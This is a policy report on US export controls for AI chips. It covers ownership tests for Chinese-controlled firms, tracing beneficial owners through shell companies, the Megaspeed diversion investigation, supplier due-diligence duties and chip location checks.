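Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, is a harder case. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that a Chinese executive used to lead the company. A manager's nationality does not make a company Chinese under any of the five tests, but a citizenship test would cover Megaspeed if a Chinese citizen also owned it. If someone else owned it and it sent chips to China, the problem would be diversion, which is illegal whoever the owner is.

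A broader test would also burden lawful businesses. Many founders and investors outside China are Chinese citizens with no connection to a Chinese AI company. Their companies would need licences for chips that competitors could buy freely, and suppliers would probably serve the competitors first. Every other customer would also have to document its owners, because sellers can't tell in advance which customers have Chinese owners. Dishonest buyers could still lie about who owns them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes, in discussing licensed sales to China, that shell companies can hide who really benefits.

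Founders have less reason to leave China if their citizenship keeps them under the same restrictions. The United States may gain when a company such as Manus moves its engineers out of China, and the Chinese government seems to regard such moves as a loss. In January 2026 its commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese export controls. However, a start-up can move its head office while its investors, research and main customers stay in China. Regulators could address this by considering where a company's management and research actually are instead of its founder's citizenship.

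### Discrimination against people of Chinese origin

A citizenship test would treat a Chinese citizen and an Indonesian citizen in Singapore differently even if they ran identical businesses and had never broken a rule. Critics can object that this punishes people for where they come from. The restrictions might also spread to people the law did not cover, because cautious sellers could start treating a Chinese surname as a warning sign. Roughly three-quarters of Singapore's citizens and permanent residents are ethnically Chinese.

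Overcautious compliance with export rules has led to discrimination before. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. In 2022 the department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

BIS has had to address a related problem in its own chip rules. The 2022 controls restricted what American citizens and residents could do for advanced chip factories in China, even when they worked for a foreign company. Although the restriction applied regardless of ethnicity, it gave employers in allied countries a reason to avoid American staff for such work. BIS later exempted individuals working for companies headquartered in those countries "to eliminate discrimination", according to the 2023 answers.

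Supporters of a citizenship test can reply that citizenship is not ethnicity. The test would cover a Chinese citizen of Korean descent but not a Singaporean whose grandparents came from Fujian. The EAR already use citizenship similarly, by treating the act of showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Requiring a licence also doesn't imply that the buyer has done anything wrong. BIS could approve applications from owners with no significant ties to China, although delays and legal fees would still put them at a disadvantage.

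A stronger reply is that the Chinese government has power over its citizens abroad. It can refuse to renew their passports or threaten their relatives at home, and its intelligence law gives it a legal basis for demanding help. But a naturalised Canadian with parents in Beijing may be just as vulnerable to this pressure. A Chinese dissident in exile, meanwhile, is unlikely to help the government. To measure the pressure accurately, BIS would have to ask about family and property in China, which would make the test much more like one of ancestry.

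Someone rich enough to buy thousands of chips can also change citizenship fairly easily. St Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country, offers citizenship for a contribution of about $250,000, less than a thousandth of the roughly $270 million that 5,000 B200s cost at the price Datasection paid. China does not recognise dual nationality, and under its law citizens who settle abroad and take another nationality lose their Chinese one. A buyer could therefore escape the test by changing citizenship.

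Residence is a better basis for a chip rule. It applies to people of any nationality who live where the Chinese government can most easily put pressure on them, and it exempts Chinese emigrants. Sellers might still profile customers carelessly, but less often, because they would have no reason to ask about citizenship or ancestry. An owner could avoid a residence test by moving, but moving one's home and working life is harder than getting a second passport. Combined with the existing headquarters and parent tests, a rule on companies that residents of China control or mostly own would cover the Shanghai businesswoman's data-centre firm and the firm that the Shenzhen company controls by contract. It would not cover a company started in Singapore by a Chinese engineer who has settled there.

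## Tracing beneficial owners through shell companies

A seller can't tell whether a customer counts as Chinese until it knows who owns and runs the customer. This is easy to find out for a company like Datasection, which is listed in Tokyo and has to disclose its large shareholders. It is harder for a shell company, which has little business and few staff and is often owned by another shell company in a different country. An investigator has to trace the owners one company at a time, then check whether the people recorded as the ultimate owners actually make the decisions and provide the money.

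### From the purchase order upwards

Suppose a Singapore company orders 1,000 B200s, worth about $54 million, for a data centre in Osaka. The supplier doesn't need a licence as long as neither the buyer nor its large customers are Chinese.

The search starts with the buyer's entry in the company register. In Singapore, anyone can buy this entry online for a few dollars. The entry lists the company's founding date, former names, share capital, directors and shareholders. A three-month-old company with S$10,000 in capital can't pay for this order by itself, and a former name may lead to a previous owner.

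The investigator then looks up what else the directors and shareholders do. Someone who sits on the boards of 200 unrelated companies is probably a nominee, a person who holds a post or shares on behalf of someone else. Nominees are legal and common. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign owners often hire one. After finding a nominee, the investigator still has to find out who gives the nominee instructions.

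If a shareholder is a company, the investigator repeats the search in that company's home register, and continues until they reach individuals, a listed company or a government. Public records often stop identifying owners before that point, for example at a company in the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders normally can't see who the shareholders are. The investigator can then only ask the buyer for the offshore company's shareholder list and decide whether to believe it.

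The person who controls a company may not appear among its owners. A founder who has officially left may still run the business, and contracts that give an outsider control are rarely public. Investigators therefore look for indirect evidence, such as who negotiated the purchase and whose instructions the engineers follow.

The source of the money can reveal more than the share register. If the owner on paper put in S$10,000 and a customer paid $54 million in advance, the customer bears most of the risk and probably has a lot of influence over what happens to the machines. But honest cloud companies also rely on their customers for finance. Datasection bought its Osaka chips on the basis of a three-year contract. Investigators therefore need to see the terms of the contract, especially who keeps the servers when it ends.

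Shared addresses are weak evidence that two companies are connected, because a single office in Wilmington, Delaware, is the registered address of more than 250,000 companies. Shared engineers are much stronger evidence, because firms that provide registered addresses don't usually supply their clients with engineers.

The last step is to use rental contracts, account records and the locations of the people who log in to find out who uses the machines. Under the remote access rule, this matters even if all the buyer's owners are Japanese.

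### Sixty per cent of 60 per cent

An investigator who has found every shareholder still has to decide how to count indirect stakes. Suppose a Shanghai resident holds 60 per cent of an offshore company, which holds 60 per cent of a Singapore company. Unrelated investors outside China hold the rest of both.

One method multiplies the stakes:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

If both companies paid out all their profits, she would receive 36 per cent of what the Singapore company earned. Under a 50 per cent threshold, the Singapore company would not count as hers.

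The other method is to look for a majority holder at each layer. She owns 60 per cent of the offshore company, so she decides how it votes. The offshore company has 60 per cent of the votes in the Singapore company, so she can choose its board, and the whole company counts as hers. The US Treasury applies its sanctions this way, with a threshold of 50 per cent at each layer, and the suspended Affiliates Rule does the same for parties on the Entity List.

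The two methods diverge further as the chain gets longer. With a third company, also held at 60 per cent, her multiplied stake falls to 21.6 per cent, and with a fourth to 13 per cent, although she still controls every company in the chain.

For a chip ban, the majority method is better, because the person who controls the board can decide who uses the servers, however small her share of the profits. Its weakness is that a small change in a stake can change the result too much. If she sold shares until she held 49 per cent of the offshore company, the majority method would attribute none of the Singapore company to her, while multiplication would attribute 29.4 per cent. In practice, she might still dominate the offshore company if its other shareholders were numerous and passive. A European Union regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, requires both multiplying stakes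 to measure ownership, with a threshold of 25 per cent, and checking separately for control through majorities or other means.

Small stakes can also add up to a majority. Suppose a Shanghai resident owns four offshore companies that hold 15, 14, 12 and 11 per cent of a Singapore company. Together they give her 52 per cent and control of the company, although a Canadian fund with the other 48 per cent looks like the dominant shareholder. An investigator who ignores every shareholder below 25 per cent will miss her.

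If four different Shanghai residents own the offshore companies, Chinese ownership totals 52 per cent under a rule that adds together the stakes of all Chinese owners. If the rule instead requires one controlling person, nobody qualifies unless the four have agreed to vote together.

### Who may read the registers

An ordinary company register lists the legal shareholders, who may be nominees or other companies. Many governments now also require companies to report their beneficial owners, usually anyone who holds a stake of about 25 per cent or more (20 per cent in Malaysia) or controls the company by other means. Most beneficial ownership registers are closed to the public.

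| Place | What anyone can look up | Who can read the beneficial ownership register |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Delaware) | The company's name, founding date and registered agent | Mainly government agencies; it no longer covers American companies |
| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, and since 2025 whether they have declared themselves nominees | Singapore's authorities |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders | The authorities and people with the owner's permission |
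| Hong Kong | Directors and shareholders | Law enforcement officers, who inspect a copy that each company keeps |
| British Virgin Islands | Directors' names, on request | The authorities; the government planned to admit people with a "legitimate interest" from 2026 |
| Cayman Islands | Directors' names, for a fee | The authorities and, since 2025, people such as journalists who can show a legitimate interest |
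| Mainland China | Most companies' shareholders and legal representatives | Chinese state bodies, and banks checking their customers |

The United States nearly had one of the largest registers of company owners. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report their owners in the first year. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out American owners. A Chinese resident can therefore own a Delaware company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia without appearing in Delaware's public records or the federal register.

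China's ordinary company register lists the shareholders of most private companies, and commercial databases use it to draw ownership charts. But users abroad have often found the official website or the databases blocked. Investigating in person carries risks. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds, and detained five employees. Later that year China widened its anti-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, which it does not define precisely. Another law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without government approval.

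These restrictions affect sellers more than governments. Singapore's police can look up a local company's declared controllers, but a server maker has to ask the customer. BIS can ask a foreign government for help, though it may wait months for an answer.

### How accurate the registers are

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, evaluates how well countries can identify the owners of companies. In 2022 it reported that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for this, but only 9 per cent were getting good enough results. It gave the United States in 2016 and China in 2019 the lowest of its four grades for effectiveness on company ownership. Both countries have since changed their laws, but the United States then exempted most of the companies its new law covered.

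The FATF grades whole systems and doesn't check individual entries. Outsiders can check entries only where a register is public, as in Britain. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that the British register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two. Britain began to require identity checks only in November 2025. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani et al., 2023) examined a separate British register of foreign companies that own property, and found that essential information about the owner was missing or closed to the public for about 71 per cent of the properties held through foreign shell companies.

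Closed registers may be just as inaccurate, but nobody outside government can find out. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how carefully the firms that set up companies check their customers. Posing as consultants who wanted an anonymous company, they wrote to thousands of these firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none at all. Firms in offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The experiment predates most of today's registers, but many registers still rely on information from the same kinds of firms.

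A register entry is best treated as a statement by the company. It is useful partly because a false entry can be an offence, which lets the authorities prosecute even when they can't prove who the real owner is.

### Megaspeed on paper

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how far this method can go. It began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes 7Road as having ties to state-backed investors.

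Megaspeed has changed owners twice. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that in March 2023 the company took the name Megaspeed and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director, and Thairath Online reports that she controlled Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. In November 2023, ownership passed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company. Thairath Online calls Swiftdata a shell company and names its owner as Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive.

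Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed, so if Tan owns all of Swiftdata, both methods of counting give him 100 per cent of Megaspeed. On paper, Megaspeed has had no Chinese parent since March 2023 and has belonged to a Singaporean since November of that year.

The timing of the second sale suggests a possible link to the chip controls. On 17 October 2023 BIS announced that it would extend them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide. Swiftdata was founded the same month, and AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Tan became its director on 31 October. If Alice Huang had been running Huang Le Limited from Hong Kong, BIS could have argued that Megaspeed's parent had its headquarters in China. However, no published evidence shows that the rule prompted the sale, and there may have been other reasons for it.

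Tan, the new owner, started his first two businesses in 1996, and the authorities have since removed most of his companies from the register or he has closed them, according to The Straits Times. A relative told the newspaper that Tan was believed to live in China. Liang writes that reporters who went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm. None of this is illegal or proves that Tan is a nominee, but an investigator would want to know how he came to own one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region.

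### Alice Huang's role

Megaspeed listed Alice Huang as managing director for only about eight months in 2023, but she apparently remained in charge for much longer. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as having been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police investigated her in 2025. The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no position there now, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

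This is the best-established fact about who controlled Megaspeed, and it could not be learned from the list of directors. Singapore's non-public register of controllers should have included her if she met the legal definition of a controller, but the government has not said whether it did.

Her role could affect whether Megaspeed counted as Chinese. The ministry describes her as a Hong Kong resident who was not based in Singapore, so a rule on companies controlled by residents of China would have covered Megaspeed while she ran it. Even the existing headquarters test might have covered it if she made the company's main decisions in Hong Kong, but the published accounts contain no information on where she made them.

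### Who paid for Megaspeed's servers

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings AsiaOne describes. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Yet financing activities brought in only $10 million in 2023, and the company spent $844,555 on investing activities in 2024. If shareholders had paid for $3 billion of servers, both figures would probably be far larger. The money more likely came from customer deposits and supplier credit.

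Internal records that Reuters reviewed point to one such customer, Alibaba. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears in some of the largest entries. One lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another lists $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

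Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of the 72-chip racks that INF Tech used in Jakarta, so these systems are probably similar racks. Apex's money would then roughly cover their purchase price. Together, the systems would contain about 76,000 chips, twice as many as ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia.

According to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026), a third agreement, worth $1.1 billion, was to add 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by the end of February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A 72-chip Blackwell rack performs 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and 44,820 is exactly 249 times that. If the agreement was for 249 of these racks, their aggregate TPP would be around 60 times the limit in the remote access rule.

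Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, and the documents contain neither the final users' names nor evidence that any hardware reached China. The $13.3 billion total includes amendments and overlapping deals, so it may count the same machines more than once. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that about $300 million of that total comes from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

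Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware up to November 2025, Thairath Online reports. That was about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* gives a higher figure of at least $7.5 billion for the shipments it connects to her.

Even if Alibaba paid for the servers, it may not have broken the law. Rentals were usually legal at the time and can involve a large deposit, and the entries that Reuters describes were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power. But if Apex chose the machines, paid for them and could decide what happened to them, BIS could argue that Apex was the real buyer and Megaspeed only its agent. The 2023 controls on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries would then have applied.

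The answer depends on unpublished terms, such as who would keep the racks after the main agreement was due to end in March 2028. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips in breach of US rules. It calls the US decision to blacklist Apex "erroneous", according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

### Whether Megaspeed's chips reached China

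The suspicion of smuggling rests partly on investigators finding fewer chips in use than Megaspeed had imported. Crypto News Navigator also describes a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in South-East Asia and advertised jobs working with restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai. This suggests that the two companies were connected and would be a good reason to inspect the Shanghai site, but it doesn't establish common ownership or that Megaspeed's chips were there. The same account notes that Malaysia's trade ministry had found no clear evidence of violations.

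Nvidia disputes the suspicion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said on 29 October 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). The company had earlier said only that it had found "substantially" all of them. Nvidia has an interest in the answer, but a physical count is better evidence on smuggling than an ownership chart. A count can't show who used the chips remotely or where they went afterward.

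The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American officials inspected Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The published accounts of the inspection don't include the number of chips the officials found.

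Singapore had started a separate investigation in February 2025. Its police want to know whether companies made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia, and whether the servers then went elsewhere. The Ministry of Home Affairs complains that it has received little information from the American server maker Supermicro, despite repeated requests to the US authorities for help. In February 2026 the police decided they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

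Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it said that an American law firm would count its chips and review its compliance with export controls.

### Jensen Huang's resignation

The case became a scandal in late October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that US authorities suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. Jensen Huang said his dealings with her were "completely normal". According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), he resigned on 12 November after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with her. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later, and President Trump said there was "no reason to believe" that his return endangered national security (*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed*, 2026).

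The spying is only alleged, unlike the affair, which has been admitted. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Alice Huang was probably an intelligence asset who shared information, not a trained spy, and that US agencies were still trying to establish her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and the Chinese government rejects them. Singapore investigated her over the servers but not for espionage.

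The Information alleges that the relationship helped Megaspeed obtain Nvidia's chips. If so, it might explain why Nvidia kept supplying a customer with such an unusual history. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to sell to a company that wanted billions of dollars of hardware. By the end of 2023, public filings showed Megaspeed's Chinese origin and its two changes of owner, so Nvidia could have seen that the company deserved a closer look without knowing about the affair. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the *New York Times* that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership.

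### Blacklisting without proof of ownership

BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. BIS also did not have to establish who really owned Megaspeed. Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

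A listing is much quicker than a full ownership investigation, but it covers only the companies that BIS names. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, according to its 2024 accounts (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). If it still has all seven, three are not on the list. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, Megaspeed's ownership does not automatically subject those three to the same restrictions.

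## What chip sellers and cloud providers must check

Suppliers can look up the companies that BIS has listed. For every other customer, they have to work out themselves whether a sale needs a licence. Many of the chip controls apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of who will use the chips or for what, so how thoroughly a supplier must check depends largely on what "knowledge" means.

### The meaning of "knowledge"

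Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer such awareness if a supplier consciously disregards facts it already has. For example, BIS could infer it if a server maker's sales staff have heard that most of the machines are "for Shenzhen" and the company ships them without asking further. BIS could also infer it if managers ordered staff never to ask.

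The definition sets no numerical threshold for "high probability". American law on foreign bribery has used the same standard since 1988, to cover bribes paid through agents, and it was added to the EAR in 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to penalise carelessness, but the older wording was still in force in August 2026. A supplier that is merely careless may therefore escape the remote access rule, but not the licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four high-risk countries, because that requirement depends on the destination.

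Each company is responsible for its own transactions. Suppose Nvidia sells chips in January for a data centre in Osaka, and the data centre signs up a large Chinese customer in September. Nvidia has not broken the remote access rule if it had no reason to expect this when it sold the chips. The data centre, not Nvidia, needs a licence to serve the customer. If the data centre goes ahead without one and Nvidia finds out, Nvidia can't simply keep repairing and upgrading the machines, because the EAR also prohibit acting with knowledge of a violation.

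### When a supplier has to ask questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells sellers in its *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* that they may normally believe what a customer says unless they notice a warning sign, or "red flag". The seller must then ask who will use the goods, where and for what. If the answers don't explain the red flag, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a seller needs a way for a worried engineer to reach the people who approve orders.

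Many of the general warning signs would fit a shell company, such as a buyer that has little business background or offers cash for something usually financed. One sign especially relevant to cloud resellers is a distributor ordering equipment for someone else to use when the seller can't tell who that is. The seller must find out before going ahead. Another sign, which concerned cloud providers that help foreign companies train certain closed models, is obsolete because BIS identified those models by a control-list entry that it removed in November 2026.

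The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 more signs that advanced chips may be diverted. They include a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling, and a cloud company that can't affirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. Some of the signs are very broad. One is that a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of almost every AI cloud company founded since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. BIS also recommends site visits or independent auditors.

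The 2025 guidance also fits the remote access rule poorly, because BIS wrote it when most rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. It singles out data centres of at least 10 megawatts for extra scrutiny. A server with eight B200s needs 14.3 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts is enough for about 5,600 of the chips. The 333 B200s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence need only 0.6 megawatts.

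BIS suggested that cloud companies attest to giving Chinese companies no access to advanced chips "for training AI models". The November rule also covers running models, so a provider could sign this truthfully and still need a licence. BIS recommended its checks especially for customers outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of allies. The group includes Japan and Australia, where Tencent reportedly rented its 15,000 Blackwells.

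### Duties added in 2026

Since January 2026, an exporter seeking case-by-case review for H200 exports to China has had to list any intended remote users that are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to get the names from the buyer or another party to the deal. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

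These questions are demanding, but they arise only when someone applies for a licence, so the list shows only who intended to use the chips at that time. A Chinese data centre can take on new customers a month after delivery. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of relevant certifications, but it doesn't commit to a particular method.

The November rule applies to far more companies. BIS says that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories are "required to perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This goes further than the older guidance, under which a seller who saw no warning signs could take the customer's word. But "robust" is vague, and BIS does not specify in its summary of the rule how many layers of ownership a company must trace or what evidence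 it may accept.

In *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis describes data centres and their suppliers as being on the "front lines" of national security law. The firm advises "risk-based" compliance, in which a company checks riskier customers more thoroughly. A university that rents 20 chips may need only a quick check, while a new company that wants 1,000 should have to produce documents.

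### An order for 1,000 chips

Suppose a three-month-old Singapore company asks to rent 1,000 B200s from a cloud reseller for six months, saying it will develop a customer-service chatbot. The reseller owns no chips and rents them from a Japanese company, whose servers are already running in Osaka. At $3 an hour per chip, roughly what Datasection charges, the contract is worth about $13 million. The chips' aggregate TPP is 36 million, three times the limit. If the Singapore company has no Chinese parent and uses the chips itself, nobody needs a licence. But it has secretly agreed to give the login details to an AI developer in Shanghai.

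| Company | What it can normally see | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The server maker's order and perhaps the intended site | Customers who arrive after the sale |
| Server maker | The Japanese company's order, site and power supply | Customers who arrive after the sale |
| Data centre owner | The reseller, the number of machines, their power use and the network addresses of logins | The reseller's customer, unless the reseller names it |
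| Reseller | The Singapore company's registration, directors, contract and payments | Who else has the login details |
| Singapore company | The whole arrangement | Nothing that matters here |

The first gap is between the reseller and the Japanese data centre owner. The reseller may want to keep its customer's name secret so that the owner can't offer the customer a better price directly. But not knowing the user is a warning sign, so the owner has to ask. It could also use its contracts to require resellers to identify anyone who rents more than, say, 100 chips.

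The reseller is in the best position to be suspicious, because a company with S$10,000 in capital has come up with $13 million. But the reseller may not need a licence itself, because it neither owns nor operates the data centre and may not count as transferring servers it never had. It could still be liable for knowingly helping someone else break the rule.

The second gap is between the Singapore company and Shanghai. If the developer's engineers connect through a computer in the Singapore office, the Japanese company sees only a Singapore IP address. Their working hours wouldn't reveal that they are in Shanghai, because the two cities are in the same time zone. A support request in Mandarin wouldn't either, because Mandarin is an official language of Singapore.

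Payments may be easier to trace. If the developer pays the deposit, the bank can see where the transfer came from, and the reseller may be able to as well. BIS expects banks to look into suspicious export deals, though it accepts that exporters generally know more about the goods. According to the law firm MassPoint, a bank may not rely unreasonably on a customer's assurances. But the developer can hide its role by paying through another company, which brings the investigation back to shell companies and their owners.

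### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers that rent out basic computing capacity, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of each foreign customer. They would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

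The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one on cybercrime that President Trump signed in January 2021 and one on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. American cloud providers therefore still seem to have no general duty to identify their customers, although they must comply with sanctions and export controls.

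A final rule would have helped most with chips in the United States, which the remote access rule doesn't cover. If a Chinese company had rented 10,000 B200s in Virginia, the provider would have had to establish the company's identity, and the government could have asked for the records. The rental would still have been legal. The rule would have made no difference in the Osaka example, because neither the Japanese company nor the reseller was selling an American provider's service.

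### What bank checks cost and achieve

Banks have done such checks for much longer. American banks have had to verify new customers' identities since 2003 and, since 2018, identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open accounts. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that these and related duties took up about 2 per cent of operating expenses in 2018 at the smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at the largest.

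Banks' checks seem to be better at giving investigators evidence than at stopping transactions. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized well under 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4 per cent of banks' suspicious activity reports led to inquiries from law enforcement. But the GAO estimated that 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations.

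A scandal at Danske Bank closely parallels the reseller problem. The Danish bank's Estonian branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for foreign customers, many of them shell companies. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to deceiving the American banks about who those customers were and how well it checked them. The American banks had relied on Danske to know its own customers, much as a data centre owner relies on a reseller.

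Cloud providers have an easier task than banks in one respect, because few companies in the world rent hundreds of advanced chips at a time, while a large bank has to watch millions of accounts. If the reseller spent $50,000 investigating the Singapore company, that would be less than 0.4 per cent of the $13 million contract. Providers should be able to afford much more thorough checks than banks make on a typical business account. But their incentive to find a problem is weak, because they would lose the customer.

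### Locating a chip by network delay

A supplier can also try to check facts about the chips directly, starting with their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 900 kilometres from Osaka, so if a chip replies to a server in Osaka in less than nine milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China.

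The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, or another machine in Osaka could answer in its place. As long as the key stays secret, a smuggler can make the reply slower but not faster. A slow reply proves little, because the cause may be a congested network. The test works less well near China's border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply within two milliseconds, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

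Tests on ordinary internet servers suggest that delay measurements can usually identify a server's region. Bamba Gueye and colleagues reported in 2006 that their version of the method had a median error of less than 25 kilometres in Western Europe and less than 100 kilometres in the United States. Zachary Weinberg and colleagues tried a harder case in 2018, using 2,269 servers whose operators had a commercial reason to misstate the country. They found that about a third were definitely not where the operators claimed, and another third might not have been. Neither test involved AI chips with signed replies.

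A location check can't identify a remote user, because it measures the distance to the chip, and the user can be anywhere. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta and Tencent's in Osaka and Sydney would all have passed, since they were where their owners said they were. Timing the user's connection doesn't solve this either, because the measurement may reach only as far as the office computer in Singapore. Location checks are useful against smuggling, and against a data centre that claims to rent out chips it has sent to China.

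### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring location checks through the Chip Security Act. The bill, introduced in May 2025, is one of three chip bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). On 9 December 2026, the newspaper expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

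How much the act achieves will depend on the method of checking. The version under discussion in November allowed for inspections of data centres, statements by companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement is easy to provide and easy to falsify. Inspectors can count chips but can't visit every data centre every week. Location signals allow frequent checks, but a chip that stops responding may be broken, disconnected for security or in China, so someone still has to check in person.

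The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

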